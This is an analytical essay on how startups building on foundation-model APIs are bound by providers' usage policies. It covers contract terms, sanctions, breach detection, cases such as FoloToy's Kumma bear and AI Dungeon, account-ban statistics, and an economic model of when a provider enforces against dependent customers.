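# How startup dependence on foundation model providers shapes usage policy enforcement

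## What does a startup agree to when it builds on another company's model?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, on which companies can build many different products. Training a leading one costs more than almost any startup can raise, so most startups pay to use a model owned by another company, called a provider. They connect their own software to the model through an API, the interface that carries each request to the model and meters it for billing. Such a startup is usually called a downstream customer because it sits between the provider and the startup's own users.

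A startup that builds on another company's model agrees by contract to follow that company's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. Providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish one. A provider can enforce its policy by cutting off a startup's access, which stops any product that runs only on that provider's model. But the provider may have given the startup free credits or may need its fees, and sometimes it sells a competing product. It is not obvious whether such ties make providers stricter or more lenient.

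### One request from a homework tutor

A hypothetical company with eleven employees and no model of its own sells a homework tutor for secondary-school students. A fourteen-year-old asks the tutor why her titration gave the wrong concentration.

The startup's software wraps the student's question in instructions she never sees (give hints before answers, refuse anything unsuitable for a child), adds the recent conversation, and sends everything to the provider's API with a secret key that identifies the startup's account. The provider's servers check the key and the account's usage limits, then run the text through the model. Automated filters may inspect the question, the answer or both. The provider returns the answer and charges the startup for the text it processed. The startup's software then shows the student the reply, perhaps after applying its own filter.

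The startup has one contract with the provider and another with the student, her parents or her school. Neither contract is between the student and the provider, so the provider knows which account sent the request but usually not who typed it. The startup knows the student but can't control how the provider trains or changes the model.

Some startups buy access to a model through a cloud company. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a startup that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI must also follow the cloud company's policies. Anthropic ordinarily has no access to the startup's requests under these terms, but it makes an exception for certain models, which affects how it finds breaches.

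### How the policy becomes binding

The API terms are the contract itself, and they cover payment, ownership and liability. The current version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* dates from June 17, 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. It gives the startup ownership of the tutor's answers and bars Anthropic from training models on them. The usage policy is a separate document about conduct. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took its current form on November 12, 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) did so eight days later.

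A clause in Anthropic's contract incorporates its usage policy "by reference", which makes the policy part of the contract even though it is on a separate web page. The startup accepts both when it clicks to consent or first uses the API, whichever comes first, and Anthropic can change the terms on 30 days' notice.

The standard terms do not require the startup to submit the tutor for review before launch. According to OpenAI's changelog, until October 2022 developers had to wait for approval of their applications, and in November 2022 OpenAI replaced registration with monitoring. The policy in force since November 20, 2026 does require OpenAI's prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models. A homework tutor that only uses a model to power its features falls outside both requirements.

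The startup's obligations toward its own users are more demanding. Anthropic requires it to warn students that factual statements in the answers may be false and need checking. It must also tell them, at the start of each chat or in the interface, that they are talking to an AI, and because the tutor serves minors, it must follow Anthropic's additional guidelines for such products. If the company began grading essays for university admission, a qualified person would have to review each grade before it counted. OpenAI forbids the use of its services for academic dishonesty, so a student who has the tutor write an essay and hands it in as her own puts the startup's account in breach. In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made safety policies for teenage users that developers can adopt. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) described them as a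 starting point, not a guarantee.

The startup's responsibility for a student's behavior has changed over time. In January 2024, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) required customers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their users comply, and Anthropic kept that wording in its May revision. The current terms drop the phrase and allow the customer "and its Users" to use the services only in compliance with the policy. A fourteen-year-old who has never seen Anthropic's terms has not agreed to them, so the startup has to be the one responsible for the student's compliance. The startup seems to have lost the defense that it made reasonable efforts, but the change is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic could already suspend a customer over a user's violation in 2024.

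The startup must also defend Anthropic and pay any judgment if someone sues Anthropic because the tutor or its students broke the usage policy, unless Anthropic's own misconduct gave rise to the claim. Each side's liability is otherwise capped at the previous twelve months' fees, but the cap does not apply to these claims, so one costly case could bankrupt a company of eleven people.

OpenAI's arrangement has been similar. Its May 2025 Services Agreement made the customer responsible for everything its end users did through its application and required the customer not to "permit" them to break the policies. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. None of these clauses requires the startup to write the provider's rules into its own terms of service. OpenAI's *Service Terms* do include such a requirement, known as a flow-down clause, for a tool that creates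 synthetic voices. The customer must require its end users to follow the same rules on consent and disclosure. For ordinary text, the startup is largely free to decide how to turn the provider's policy into rules for students, though better drafting could narrow that freedom.

### Safety rules and commercial rules

The usage policy and the API terms mix rules that protect people with rules that protect the provider's business. A provider may have good reason to enforce one kind and overlook the other.

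Safety rules are meant to prevent harm to people. Anthropic forbids customers to "fetishize or sexualize minors", including in fiction and roleplay. OpenAI forbids "promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise behavior to minors". If the tutor broke either rule, it would harm a child.

Commercial rules protect the provider from losing money or customers. Anthropic's customers may not use the API "to build a competing product or service" and may not resell access without approval. OpenAI's 2025 agreement barred customers from using the model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's.

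OpenAI's present version of that last rule is best read as a commercial one that has some safety benefit. It restricts distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI now defends the ban on the grounds that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards, which is a real danger. But the ban covers only models meant as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's, so it applies to a competing model with excellent safeguards and not to a badly behaved model that replaces nothing OpenAI sells. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the new wording as a clarification of existing restrictions.

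This restriction can also keep a startup dependent on its provider. If the tutor company trained a small model on its best transcripts so that it could stop paying for the API, no student would be harmed, but the company would breach its agreement unless the agreement made an exception.

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Klyman, a researcher at Stanford and Harvard, measured how common the two kinds of rule are. The policies of 30 developers, as they stood in April 2024, contained 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six developers explicitly banned misinformation, and the same number banned harassment. Twenty-one named child sexual abuse material or other harm to children, seven named weapons, and four named content that encourages eating disorders. Anthropic had the most restrictions, with 69, while OpenAI and Cohere had 46 each and Perplexity had 12.

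Of the 30 developers, 22 barred customers from training models on their outputs or from building a competing service. About as many explicitly banned child abuse material, though all 30 covered it by prohibiting illegal content.

These counts cover only the restrictions that developers have written down. A developer with 69 restrictions may enforce fewer of them than a developer with 12, and outsiders have had little way to tell. In an earlier post under the same title, Klyman reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed in 2023 how they enforced their policies, and that only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

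### What a provider can do about a breach

Providers have a range of sanctions, and apart from the process for finding breaches, which is a separate matter, the contracts leave them wide discretion over which to use. From mildest to most severe:

1. Warning. Anthropic may simply tell the startup to stop. It added warnings to its list of sanctions only in the November 2026 policy, according to ConductAtlas; the earlier wording began with throttling.
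2. Lower limits. The provider cuts the number of requests the startup may send in a given time, and the tutor slows down or fails in the early evening, when students do their homework.
3. Blocked requests. Filters refuse particular questions or answers while the rest go through. Anthropic points out that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, so this is often a precaution and no penalty at all.
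4. Withheld models. Anthropic offers some models and features only through programs to which customers must apply, and it can withdraw a customer's place. The tutor keeps running on what it has while its rivals move to something better.
5. Suspension. Anthropic can switch off part or all of the startup's access once it reasonably believes that the startup, or any one of its users, is violating the policy.
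6. Termination. The contract ends. For a material breach Anthropic gives 30 days' notice, and the startup can save the contract by fixing the problem within that time.

A startup gets a month to fix a breach before its contract can be terminated, but a suspension, though less severe, can begin at once. Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension and accepts no liability for the startup's losses. A week's suspension during exam season could hurt a tutoring company more than a termination it sees coming.

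Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI could ask the startup to remove a single offending student and step in only if the startup failed to do so. The agreement also let OpenAI limit or suspend the whole service for any violation of its policies, whereas the standard in the older *Business Terms* was "repeated or material violations". Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal.

A provider can end the relationship even if the startup has followed every rule. Anthropic can terminate for convenience, meaning without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. It can also suspend service if supplying the customer would become materially more expensive. This makes enforcement difficult to study from outside, since a provider can drop a customer without accusing it of anything.

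### Four kinds of dependence

The market for models is large and concentrated. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $12.5 billion on model APIs. The $37 billion also includes spending on finished applications, though secondary accounts sometimes present the whole sum as payments for API access. Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

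Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so there is reason for caution about the ranking. The concentration is harder to doubt, because shifting some percentage points among the three leaders wouldn't change their combined share of about nine-tenths. The figures are also a year old and describe enterprise buyers in general, not startups. A startup may rely on one provider for everything, as the tutor company does.

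That reliance takes several forms. One is subsidy, since free credits or discounted prices may keep the tutor affordable. Another is switching cost, the money, time and quality the company would lose by moving to a different provider. It would have to rewrite its hidden instructions, test them again on the new model, and follow a new usage policy. Klyman compared Anthropic's policy with those of six other developers whose models Amazon's cloud also sold, and found that it agreed with each of them on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories.

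A provider can also depend on its customers for revenue. A customer that brings in a noticeable share of that revenue can ask for concessions that the tutor company cannot. Published policies already allow special terms. OpenAI grants specific partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for certain government customers.

The provider may also compete with the startup by selling its own product to the same users. Anthropic bans competing products but doesn't define "competing". If it launched a study assistant for teenagers, the tutor company could violate that ban without having changed its own product.

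## How do providers detect a breach, and what do they do about it?

A provider can punish only the breaches it finds, and it knows little about the products that run on its models. It receives an account registration and a stream of text from the homework tutor, and may later receive a complaint from a parent. It can question the startup at sign-up, run automated filters on each request, search its stored logs and have staff read anything suspicious. If the startup labels its users, the provider can also tell one student from another. Each check misses some breaches, and most of the checks stop working when the startup buys the model through a cloud company.

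### Questions at sign-up

In 2022, OpenAI stopped approving applications before launch. In March 2026, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys every year, looked at how much vetting the leading providers still did. Its researchers posed as a toy company, "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", and sought developer access from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic (da Costa, *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*).

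Four of five model providers asked researchers "no substantive vetting questions", Landymore reported in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, for the technology site Futurism. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI wanted only basic information such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to do with its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Anthropic's questions did not prevent this, since its platform was one of the three, along with Google's and OpenAI's, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewritten version of an NBC News story.

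The result looks worst for Google. Its terms forbid developers to use its models in any service directed at people under 18 or likely to attract them, so a children's teddy bear broke the rules even if all its responses were appropriate. OpenAI and Anthropic allow products for children if the developer adds safeguards, and opening an account to build one does not breach their terms. OpenAI failed by learning nothing about who would use the product. R.J. Cross, who led the PIRG report, told Futurism that if she were a provider, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they intended to make something for children. Anthropic could compile that list from the answers it collects.

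That list would have gaps, because applicants can lie and some may have registered as individuals. Anthropic's terms require organizations to accept extra guidelines on products for minors, but NBC News found that developers who register as an "individual" are never shown them, according to NBC News Clone. The founder of the tutoring company could easily have opened the account in her own name before she hired anyone.

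PIRG tested only whether it could get access to the models. Its bears were simulations, so the test can't show whether a provider would have caught a real toy after some weeks of conversations with children. PIRG also looked at toys already on sale and found more than 20 whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's models and five whose makers claimed to use Google's. These counts are uncertain because some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products and some claimed to use both companies' systems.

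In April 2026, Anthropic was rolling out identity verification "for a few use cases", according to a help page preserved in *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Users may have to prove who they are before they can use certain capabilities. This makes it harder for a banned developer to come back under another name, but Anthropic can't use it to find out what an honest developer is building.

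### Reading the traffic

The automated filters that inspect the tutor's requests are classifiers, programs (often small models) that score text for signs of forbidden content. OpenAI says it runs classifiers on API traffic to help protect minors. On its own services, Anthropic also uses hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse images.

Classifiers work best when the text alone shows the breach, as with a request for sexual material about a child, which breaks the policy whoever sends it. They work much less well when the breach depends on the audience. An explanation of bondage may be acceptable in a product for adults but is a serious violation when a teddy bear gives it to a five-year-old. The startup's hidden instructions sometimes reveal the audience ("you are a friendly bear who talks to small children"), so a provider that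 screens those instructions has a better chance of detecting such a breach than one that screens only the conversation.

Providers cannot check compliance with some duties from the traffic alone. The notice that students are talking to an AI may appear only on the startup's screen. If the company graded admission essays, Anthropic would see the model's grade but not whether a qualified person had checked it.

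Classifiers also raise false alarms. A fourteen-year-old's question about titration uses much of the same vocabulary as a question about making something dangerous. In April 2026 a business customer posted a forum complaint titled *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, saying that Anthropic had shut out the whole organization without giving a reason. The customer wondered whether conversations about fertilizer or GPS satellites had set off a filter, and had not heard back from the company. Anthropic may have had good grounds, but the customer could not find out which conversations to avoid, and its administrators could no longer see the bill.

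A provider can respond more narrowly if it knows which end user sent a request. Without that information, it can't easily tell one student who asks for bomb instructions fifty times from fifty students who each ask once. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers attach an identifier to each request, such as a scrambled version of a username. The provider can then ask the startup to remove only the student responsible. However, the identifier contains no name or age, and a student who opens a second account with the tutor gets a new identifier.

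Stored logs help providers detect breaches that become clear only over time. In PIRG's 2026 toy tests, two toys refused less reliably as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A provider that judges each exchange separately could miss this change, while one that keeps the conversation can go back and read it. But OpenAI normally kept API data for only 30 days in 2025, so if a parent complained in March about something a toy said in January, the record might have been gone. Some customers also have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and outputs.

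Human reviewers work from the same text as the classifier and can't tell any better who is typing. But they understand context and can look beyond the log. A reviewer can recognize a chemistry lesson, or open the startup's website and find that the product is a plush rabbit for three-year-olds. Staff can review only a small part of the traffic this way, so in practice they read what the classifiers flag.

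### When the startup buys through a cloud company

If the tutoring company used Claude through Amazon or Google, the cloud company would be responsible for monitoring, since Anthropic ordinarily sees none of those requests. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock describes an automated system in which no person reads customers' prompts, while Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, by default may have its own staff review prompts that its filters flag. In either case, the model's owner depends on the cloud company or an outsider to report a breach.

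Sign-up questions can carry over after the move better than monitoring does. Amazon has required first-time users of Anthropic's models on Bedrock to describe their intended use. The tutoring company would therefore still have to declare that it serves schoolchildren, but Anthropic could not compare that answer with the company's traffic.

When a company gets access to a model through an intermediary, the provider may be unable to tell quickly whether the company's product uses that model. In December 2025, after PIRG had drawn sexual conversation out of a talking rabbit made by Alilo, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI was still investigating whether Alilo's traffic ran over its API. A search by domain misses a toymaker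 that buys access through a cloud company, a contractor or an app developer instead of registering an account under its own name.

### FoloToy

Outsiders can see the product, its packaging and the age printed on it, which the provider can't. Anthropic relies on outsiders to some extent. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes enforcement as a combination of the company's own detection and reports from users. PIRG was again the outsider in the best-documented breach by a downstream customer, FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker that sells a $99 teddy bear called Kumma.

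- **Mid-November 2025.** PIRG publishes U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025), its first annual toy survey to include AI toys. Kumma runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and in that setting it explains sexual fetishes at length and asks the supposed child which would be "the most fun to explore". With a model from the French company Mistral selected instead, it tells researchers where to find knives, pills and matches.
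- **Within days.** OpenAI suspends FoloToy. "We suspended this developer for violating our policies," a spokesperson tells NPR, in a statement carried by OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy takes its AI toys off the market and announces a safety audit of all its products.
- **Late November 2025.** FoloToy resumes sales after what it calls a "full week of rigorous review". Customers who open its web portal to choose a model for Kumma now find two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, asks both companies whether OpenAI has reinstated FoloToy. Neither answers.
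- **December 2025.** PIRG learns from FoloToy that the company does not use the content filters OpenAI offers and relies on a moderation system of its own, as Futurism reports.
- **March 2026.** FoloToy still claims to offer GPT-5.1. OpenAI tells PIRG that FoloToy's access is still revoked.
- **November 2026.** PIRG tests Kumma again. The bear now cuts off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

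The companies' accounts from March still conflict, and nobody has published evidence that settles the matter. The report that OpenAI had restored access relied on the menu in FoloToy's portal, which shows what FoloToy offered its customers, not what OpenAI allowed. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it no longer had. It may also have opened a new account under another name, which PIRG's sign-up test suggests would have been easy. Landymore raises the possibility that FoloToy was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but GPT-5.1 is not one of them, so the menu label would have been wrong. If FoloToy bought access through a cloud company, both companies' statements could be true, because OpenAI could have closed FoloToy's account while Microsoft continued to provide the model.

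None of these possibilities reflects well on OpenAI's enforcement. If OpenAI restored access in November, it accepted an audit that took about a week, just before the holiday shopping season. If it did not, a company it had banned for endangering children was able to evade the ban, or to keep selling toys under OpenAI's name for months.

The case also raises doubts about OpenAI's monitoring. The company says it runs classifiers on every developer's traffic, and Kumma's conversations went through its API, yet the suspension came only after PIRG published its findings. PIRG's test chats may have been too few to trigger an alert about the whole account. The classifiers may also have labeled the conversations as an adult's.

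The suspension alone could not have taken Kumma off the market, because the bear could already use another company's model. FoloToy withdrew the toy while newspapers around the world were writing about it. That publicity and the newer models may each have contributed as much to the bear's later improvement as OpenAI did.

### Other suspensions on safety grounds

Four earlier cases are publicly documented well enough to compare with FoloToy's. All involved OpenAI, which opened its API in 2020 and had few rivals for some time.

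In May 2021 *Wired* reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system had detected players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI told the game's maker, the startup Latitude, to act at once. Latitude installed a filter, and players soon complained that it blocked innocent text, such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop.

One programmer, Jason Rohrer, built Project December, a website where people could create chatbots that imitated anyone they liked. A man used it to simulate his dead fiancée, and a newspaper story about him brought a rush of visitors. Rohrer asked OpenAI to raise his usage limit. According to *The Register*, OpenAI then looked at the project and demanded a content filter and automated monitoring of users' conversations. Rohrer refused, and OpenAI cut him off in September 2021.

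The startup Delphi built Dean.Bot, which imitated the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips, for a political group that supported him. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account after *The Washington Post* wrote about the group. OpenAI's rules at the time banned political campaigning and the impersonation of real people without their consent.

A year later, an engineer posted videos of a motorized rifle that aimed and fired in response to spoken commands, which he relayed through OpenAI's API. OpenAI ended his access and told Futurism that it had identified the violation itself before the site's reporters got in touch, but by then the videos had spread widely.

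| Case | Customer | Who found the breach | Sanction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon, 2021 | Small startup | OpenAI's monitoring | Order to fix the product; no suspension | Not applicable |
| Project December, 2021 | One programmer | OpenAI, after press coverage and a request from the developer | Termination | No end date announced |
| Dean.Bot, 2024 | Startup | Press | Suspension | No end date announced |
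| Voice-controlled rifle, 2025 | One engineer | OpenAI, by its own account; videos already public | Access ended | No end date announced |
| FoloToy, 2025 | Toymaker | PIRG | Suspension | Under two weeks, or still in force in March 2026 |

OpenAI clearly detected one of the five breaches, at AI Dungeon, through its own monitoring. The company says it also detected the rifle breach itself. It identified the problem with Project December only after the developer wrote to ask for more capacity. Journalists or campaigners exposed the other two.

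Providers probably find a larger share of breaches themselves than these five cases suggest, though nobody outside the companies can say how much larger. Cases become public because a journalist or a campaign group takes an interest, and people who expose a product usually report the suspension that follows. When a provider discovers a breach itself and sends a warning, neither the provider nor the customer has much reason to announce it. Rohrer's case is known mainly because he was willing to talk about it.

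The same caution applies because the customers were small. OpenAI is unlikely to have missed any one customer's fees, so the cases show that it will act when it stands to lose little revenue, but not what it would do about a customer that mattered to its revenue.

Latitude, which cooperated by adding a filter, received the mildest sanction and kept its access. Rohrer lost his access because he refused to add one. OpenAI seems to have sought a fix in both cases before considering punishment. It was quicker to suspend Delphi and FoloToy, whose breaches the press had already reported.

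### Providers' own figures

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025. The number rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, according to Anthropic's January 2026 update, as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for better appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
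| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reversed roughly one account ban in 850. About one ban in 28 was appealed, and about one appeal in 30 succeeded. The low reversal rate could mean that nearly all the bans were correct. It could also mean that many of the accounts were disposable and their owners didn't bother to appeal, or that appeals seldom change a decision.

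The figures contain almost no information about startups, because Anthropic's totals don't separate a person who misused the chatbot for an afternoon from a company whose product stopped working. The totals also combine bans under safety rules with bans under commercial rules, since the grounds for a ban include violations of the general terms and of the rules on which countries may use Claude. The doubling during 2025 is hard to interpret too, because Anthropic was gaining users quickly and a larger service attracts more abuse.

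OpenAI has focused more on case reports. By October 2025 it had described more than 40 networks of accounts it had shut down since February 2024. Most were propaganda, fraud or hacking operations rather than startups that were careless with children.

### How providers answer their critics

OpenAI responded to PIRG's sign-up test by saying that minors "deserve strong protections", that every developer must follow its policies, and that it runs classifiers and acts when it finds violations. It had given almost the same answer three months earlier, when reporters asked about Alilo's rabbit. This answer describes what OpenAI does after a developer has access, and doesn't address PIRG's complaint about what it fails to ask beforehand.

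OpenAI has also said that toymakers are responsible for keeping age-inappropriate content away from minors. This is partly reasonable, since the toymaker designs the product and knows who will use it. But in November 2025 FoloToy had that responsibility and its own moderation system, and Kumma still talked to researchers about fetishes. Cross objects that some companies have not released child-safe versions of their own chatbots, yet let anyone with a credit card build a children's product on the same technology.

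An Anthropic spokesperson told NBC News that the company requires its own users to be over 18 because young people are at greater risk of harm from chatbots, and pointed to the requirements it already sets for developers who serve minors. Google and xAI did not reply.

Stricter vetting eventually came from a retailer, Amazon. On November 23, 2026, more than 150 organizations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children. By December 3, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, and had told reporters that brands must get approval before listing an AI toy and meet extra safety and privacy requirements (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). The removed brands included Alilo, whose rabbit had given PIRG's researchers sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row. Fairplay complained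 that a few toys had slipped through and that Amazon had not explained how the approvals would work.

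## Should dependence make a provider stricter or more lenient in theory?

Amazon probably lost little by removing eight brands of chatbot toys. A model provider often has more to lose by cutting off a customer for a breach, because the customer pays it every month or may later. The provider may also gain from the removal if the customer sells a competing product. A simple model of both sides' decisions shows when these interests outweigh the harm.

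### Two decisions

Suppose a provider has found a breach and is deciding whether to remove the customer. Removal pays if

pH + r > m + c

On the left, p is the chance that someone traces harm from the customer's product to the provider, and H is what the provider then loses in damages, business and reputation. Multiplying p by H gives the expected loss from keeping the customer. The gain from weakening a rival is r. On the right, m is the profit the provider gives up, and c is what it loses by investigating and by alarming other customers, who may wonder whether they will be cut off too.

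The startup has an earlier decision to make, which is whether to pay for a safeguard that the rules require. Paying is worthwhile if

qD > k

where q is the chance that the provider will sanction it for going without, D is its loss if the provider cuts it off, and k is the cost of the safeguard.

A provider that follows only its own interest will be too lenient about harm that nobody traces back to it. If the homework tutor gives a student dangerous dieting advice and nobody connects the advice with the provider, the provider loses nothing even though the student suffers.

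The provider's main reason to act against a customer who breaks a safety rule is pH, but when a customer breaks a commercial rule, for example by training a competing model, pH is close to zero and the provider acts mostly because of r.

### The tutoring company and a very large customer

The following figures are invented. The tutoring company runs on free credits, and the provider discovers that the company has no filter for unsuitable answers. There is a 1% chance that someone will trace harm to the provider, at a cost of $2 million, so the expected cost is $20,000. The company does not compete with the provider, so r is zero. Investigating takes $5,000 of staff time. The credits cost the provider $15,000 in computing and the company pays nothing, so m is minus $15,000 if we count only current revenue and costs.

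On these figures the provider should remove the company. But it would also save money by removing a perfectly safe company on credits, so the calculation must be leaving out the reason it gave the credits. Suppose the company has a 5% chance of growing into a customer worth $1.5 million in profit. That raises m by $75,000 to $60,000, and the provider keeps the company. It would do the same at any chance above 2%.

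The very large customer brings in $50 million of profit over the same period. Removing it would cost the provider another $10 million, mainly because doing so would alarm other large customers. Millions of people use the customer's product, so a scandal would cost the provider $400 million.

| Customer | Expected cost of harm (pH) | Profit lost (m) | Other costs (c) | Remove? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
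| Tutoring company, today's money only | $20,000 | −$15,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Tutoring company, with future revenue | $20,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Large customer, p = 5% | $20 million | $50 million | $10 million | No |
| Large customer, p = 20% | $80 million | $50 million | $10 million | Yes |

The provider should remove the large customer once p passes 15%. If future revenue is counted, the threshold for the tutoring company is only 3.25%, and a single newspaper story would push p far above that. This may be partly why OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's report.

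Whether the tutoring company buys safeguards depends on how likely it thinks a sanction is. Say a filter and someone to review flagged conversations would cost $20,000, and losing access would cost $150,000 in lost sales and rewriting code. The safeguards are worth buying only if q, the chance of a sanction, is above about 13%. Providers have missed enough breaches that the founder could reasonably guess 5%, in which case she wouldn't buy them.

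The large customer would lose $300 million if the provider cut it off, and its safeguard costs $6 million, so a 2% chance of removal (q) should be enough to make it comply. But if the customer believes p is only 5%, it will expect the provider to lose money by removing it, and q falls to almost nothing. A customer with a great deal to lose can therefore still ignore a rule, because it doesn't expect the provider to remove it.

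### Ordering a repair

So far the provider has had only two options, but real providers have more. In *Platform Rules*, Boudreau and Hagiu compared platform owners to private regulators who control access to a platform and what people do on it. They drew on cases as different as Facebook and Harvard Business School, and found that owners combine legal, technological and informational tools with prices. Their framework describes these tools but doesn't predict how strictly an owner with divided interests will use them.

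In the worked example, the provider does better by ordering a fix than by removing the customer. Suppose it can order the tutoring company to install a filter that removes four-fifths of the risk, and that checking the filter takes $2,000 of staff time. The order reduces expected harm by $16,000 and leaves the provider $14,000 better off, while removal would leave it $45,000 worse off. Even for the large customer at p = 20%, where removal is worth $20 million to the provider, an order that costs $2 million and removes the same share of the risk is worth $62 million.

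A provider should therefore usually try a repair first and remove customers who refuse, much as OpenAI did with AI Dungeon and Project December. The removal rule still matters because it determines which customers can refuse. At p = 5%, the large customer can refuse the filter, so the provider's best response is a sanction that costs the provider little, such as withholding its newest model until the customer complies.

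### Who pays for the harm

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should impose liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. A provider fits this description well if the customer has no other model to use, and less well if the customer can switch within an hour. The paper is concerned with parties who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries, but a provider does benefit a little from misconduct because it charges for every request in a harmful conversation.

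*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform in this position, which earns a fee each time a firm interacts with a user. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction than safe firms do, but the damage they cause exceeds their gain. The platform can raise its price to drive harmful firms away, or it can pay to detect and block them. If harmful firms would have to pay for little of the damage, a higher price drives out the safe firms first, so the platform can remove the harmful ones effectively only by detecting and blocking them.

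In that situation, the platform spends money on detection only if the fee from each harmful firm it keeps is smaller than the damages it expects to pay for that firm. This is the removal rule with r and c set to zero. If the platform isn't legally liable and the firms can't pay damages either, the platform makes no effort to detect harmful firms. Under full liability, it may spend more on detection than is good for society, because it ignores what blocked firms lose.

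These results assume that users can't refuse to deal with particular firms, but Hua and Spier also studied a version in which users can. In that version, users who observe the platform's efforts and fully account for the risk will pay less for dangerous products, which gives the platform a reason to screen firms even without liability. Hua and Spier mention children as users who give too little weight to future harm, so the version in which users can't refuse is probably the better guide to a homework tutor or a talking toy bear.

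They also assume that the platform can't charge a firm extra after identifying it as harmful. They note that if it could, it would have more reason to keep such firms. A provider that negotiates prices privately with its largest customers may be able to charge them extra in this way.

The tutoring company resembles the firms in the model that can't pay, so its promise to cover the provider's legal costs is worth little. A large customer can afford to keep the same promise, which lowers the part of H that consists of legal bills but doesn't protect the provider's reputation.

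At present, a provider probably risks mainly its reputation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), product-liability rules are hard to apply to the provider of a defective model, and a party that faces no liability has an incentive to take too little care. If that is right, p depends heavily on whether a journalist or a campaign group takes an interest.

A provider that faces neither lawsuits nor bad publicity can still have a commercial reason to care about safety, because customers will pay more for a safer model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled one provider that serves several competing firms, with the firms bearing all the costs of accidents. The provider bargains with each firm over the fee and captures only part of the value its safety work creates, so it may invest less than would maximize the industry's combined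 profit. It invests more when firms pay a flat subscription than when they pay by the amount of text, because usage charges make firms use the model less. Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and considers only everyday errors, not catastrophes. The investment also goes into the model itself, and a provider can have a safe model while ignoring who uses it.

### Large customers and the evidence from auditors

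In the worked example, the large customer kept its access at p = 5% because its profit was large compared with the expected harm. But profit and harm tend to grow together. A product with twice as many users brings the provider roughly twice the profit and has twice as many chances to hurt someone. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) models the same link for platforms that sell advertising or data, where more users bring in more revenue but also increase the harm.

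The effect of size depends on which grows faster. Let R be the customer's revenue, and suppose that profit is bR and the expected cost of harm is aRˢ. With no rivalry, the provider removes the customer if

aRˢ > bR + c

If s is 1, harm and profit grow at the same rate, so a large customer gets no special leniency. If a is also greater than b, a large customer is at more risk than a small one, whose breach may not be worth the cost of investigating. If s is above 1, the provider removes customers that are sufficiently large. The largest customers get leniency because of their size only if s is below 1.

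Dependence could make a provider either stricter or more lenient. Journalists test famous products more often than obscure ones, so p rises with H, which pushes s up. But a large customer can afford its own safety staff and good lawyers, and a provider has only so much reputation to lose.

Nobody has measured s for AI providers. Auditors face a similar conflict because the companies whose accounts they judge also pay them, and researchers have studied this conflict for decades. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) measured how important 6,747 American companies were to the local Big Five accounting offices that audited them in fiscal 1996. Even the largest client made up less than 0.2% of a firm's national total, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's total.

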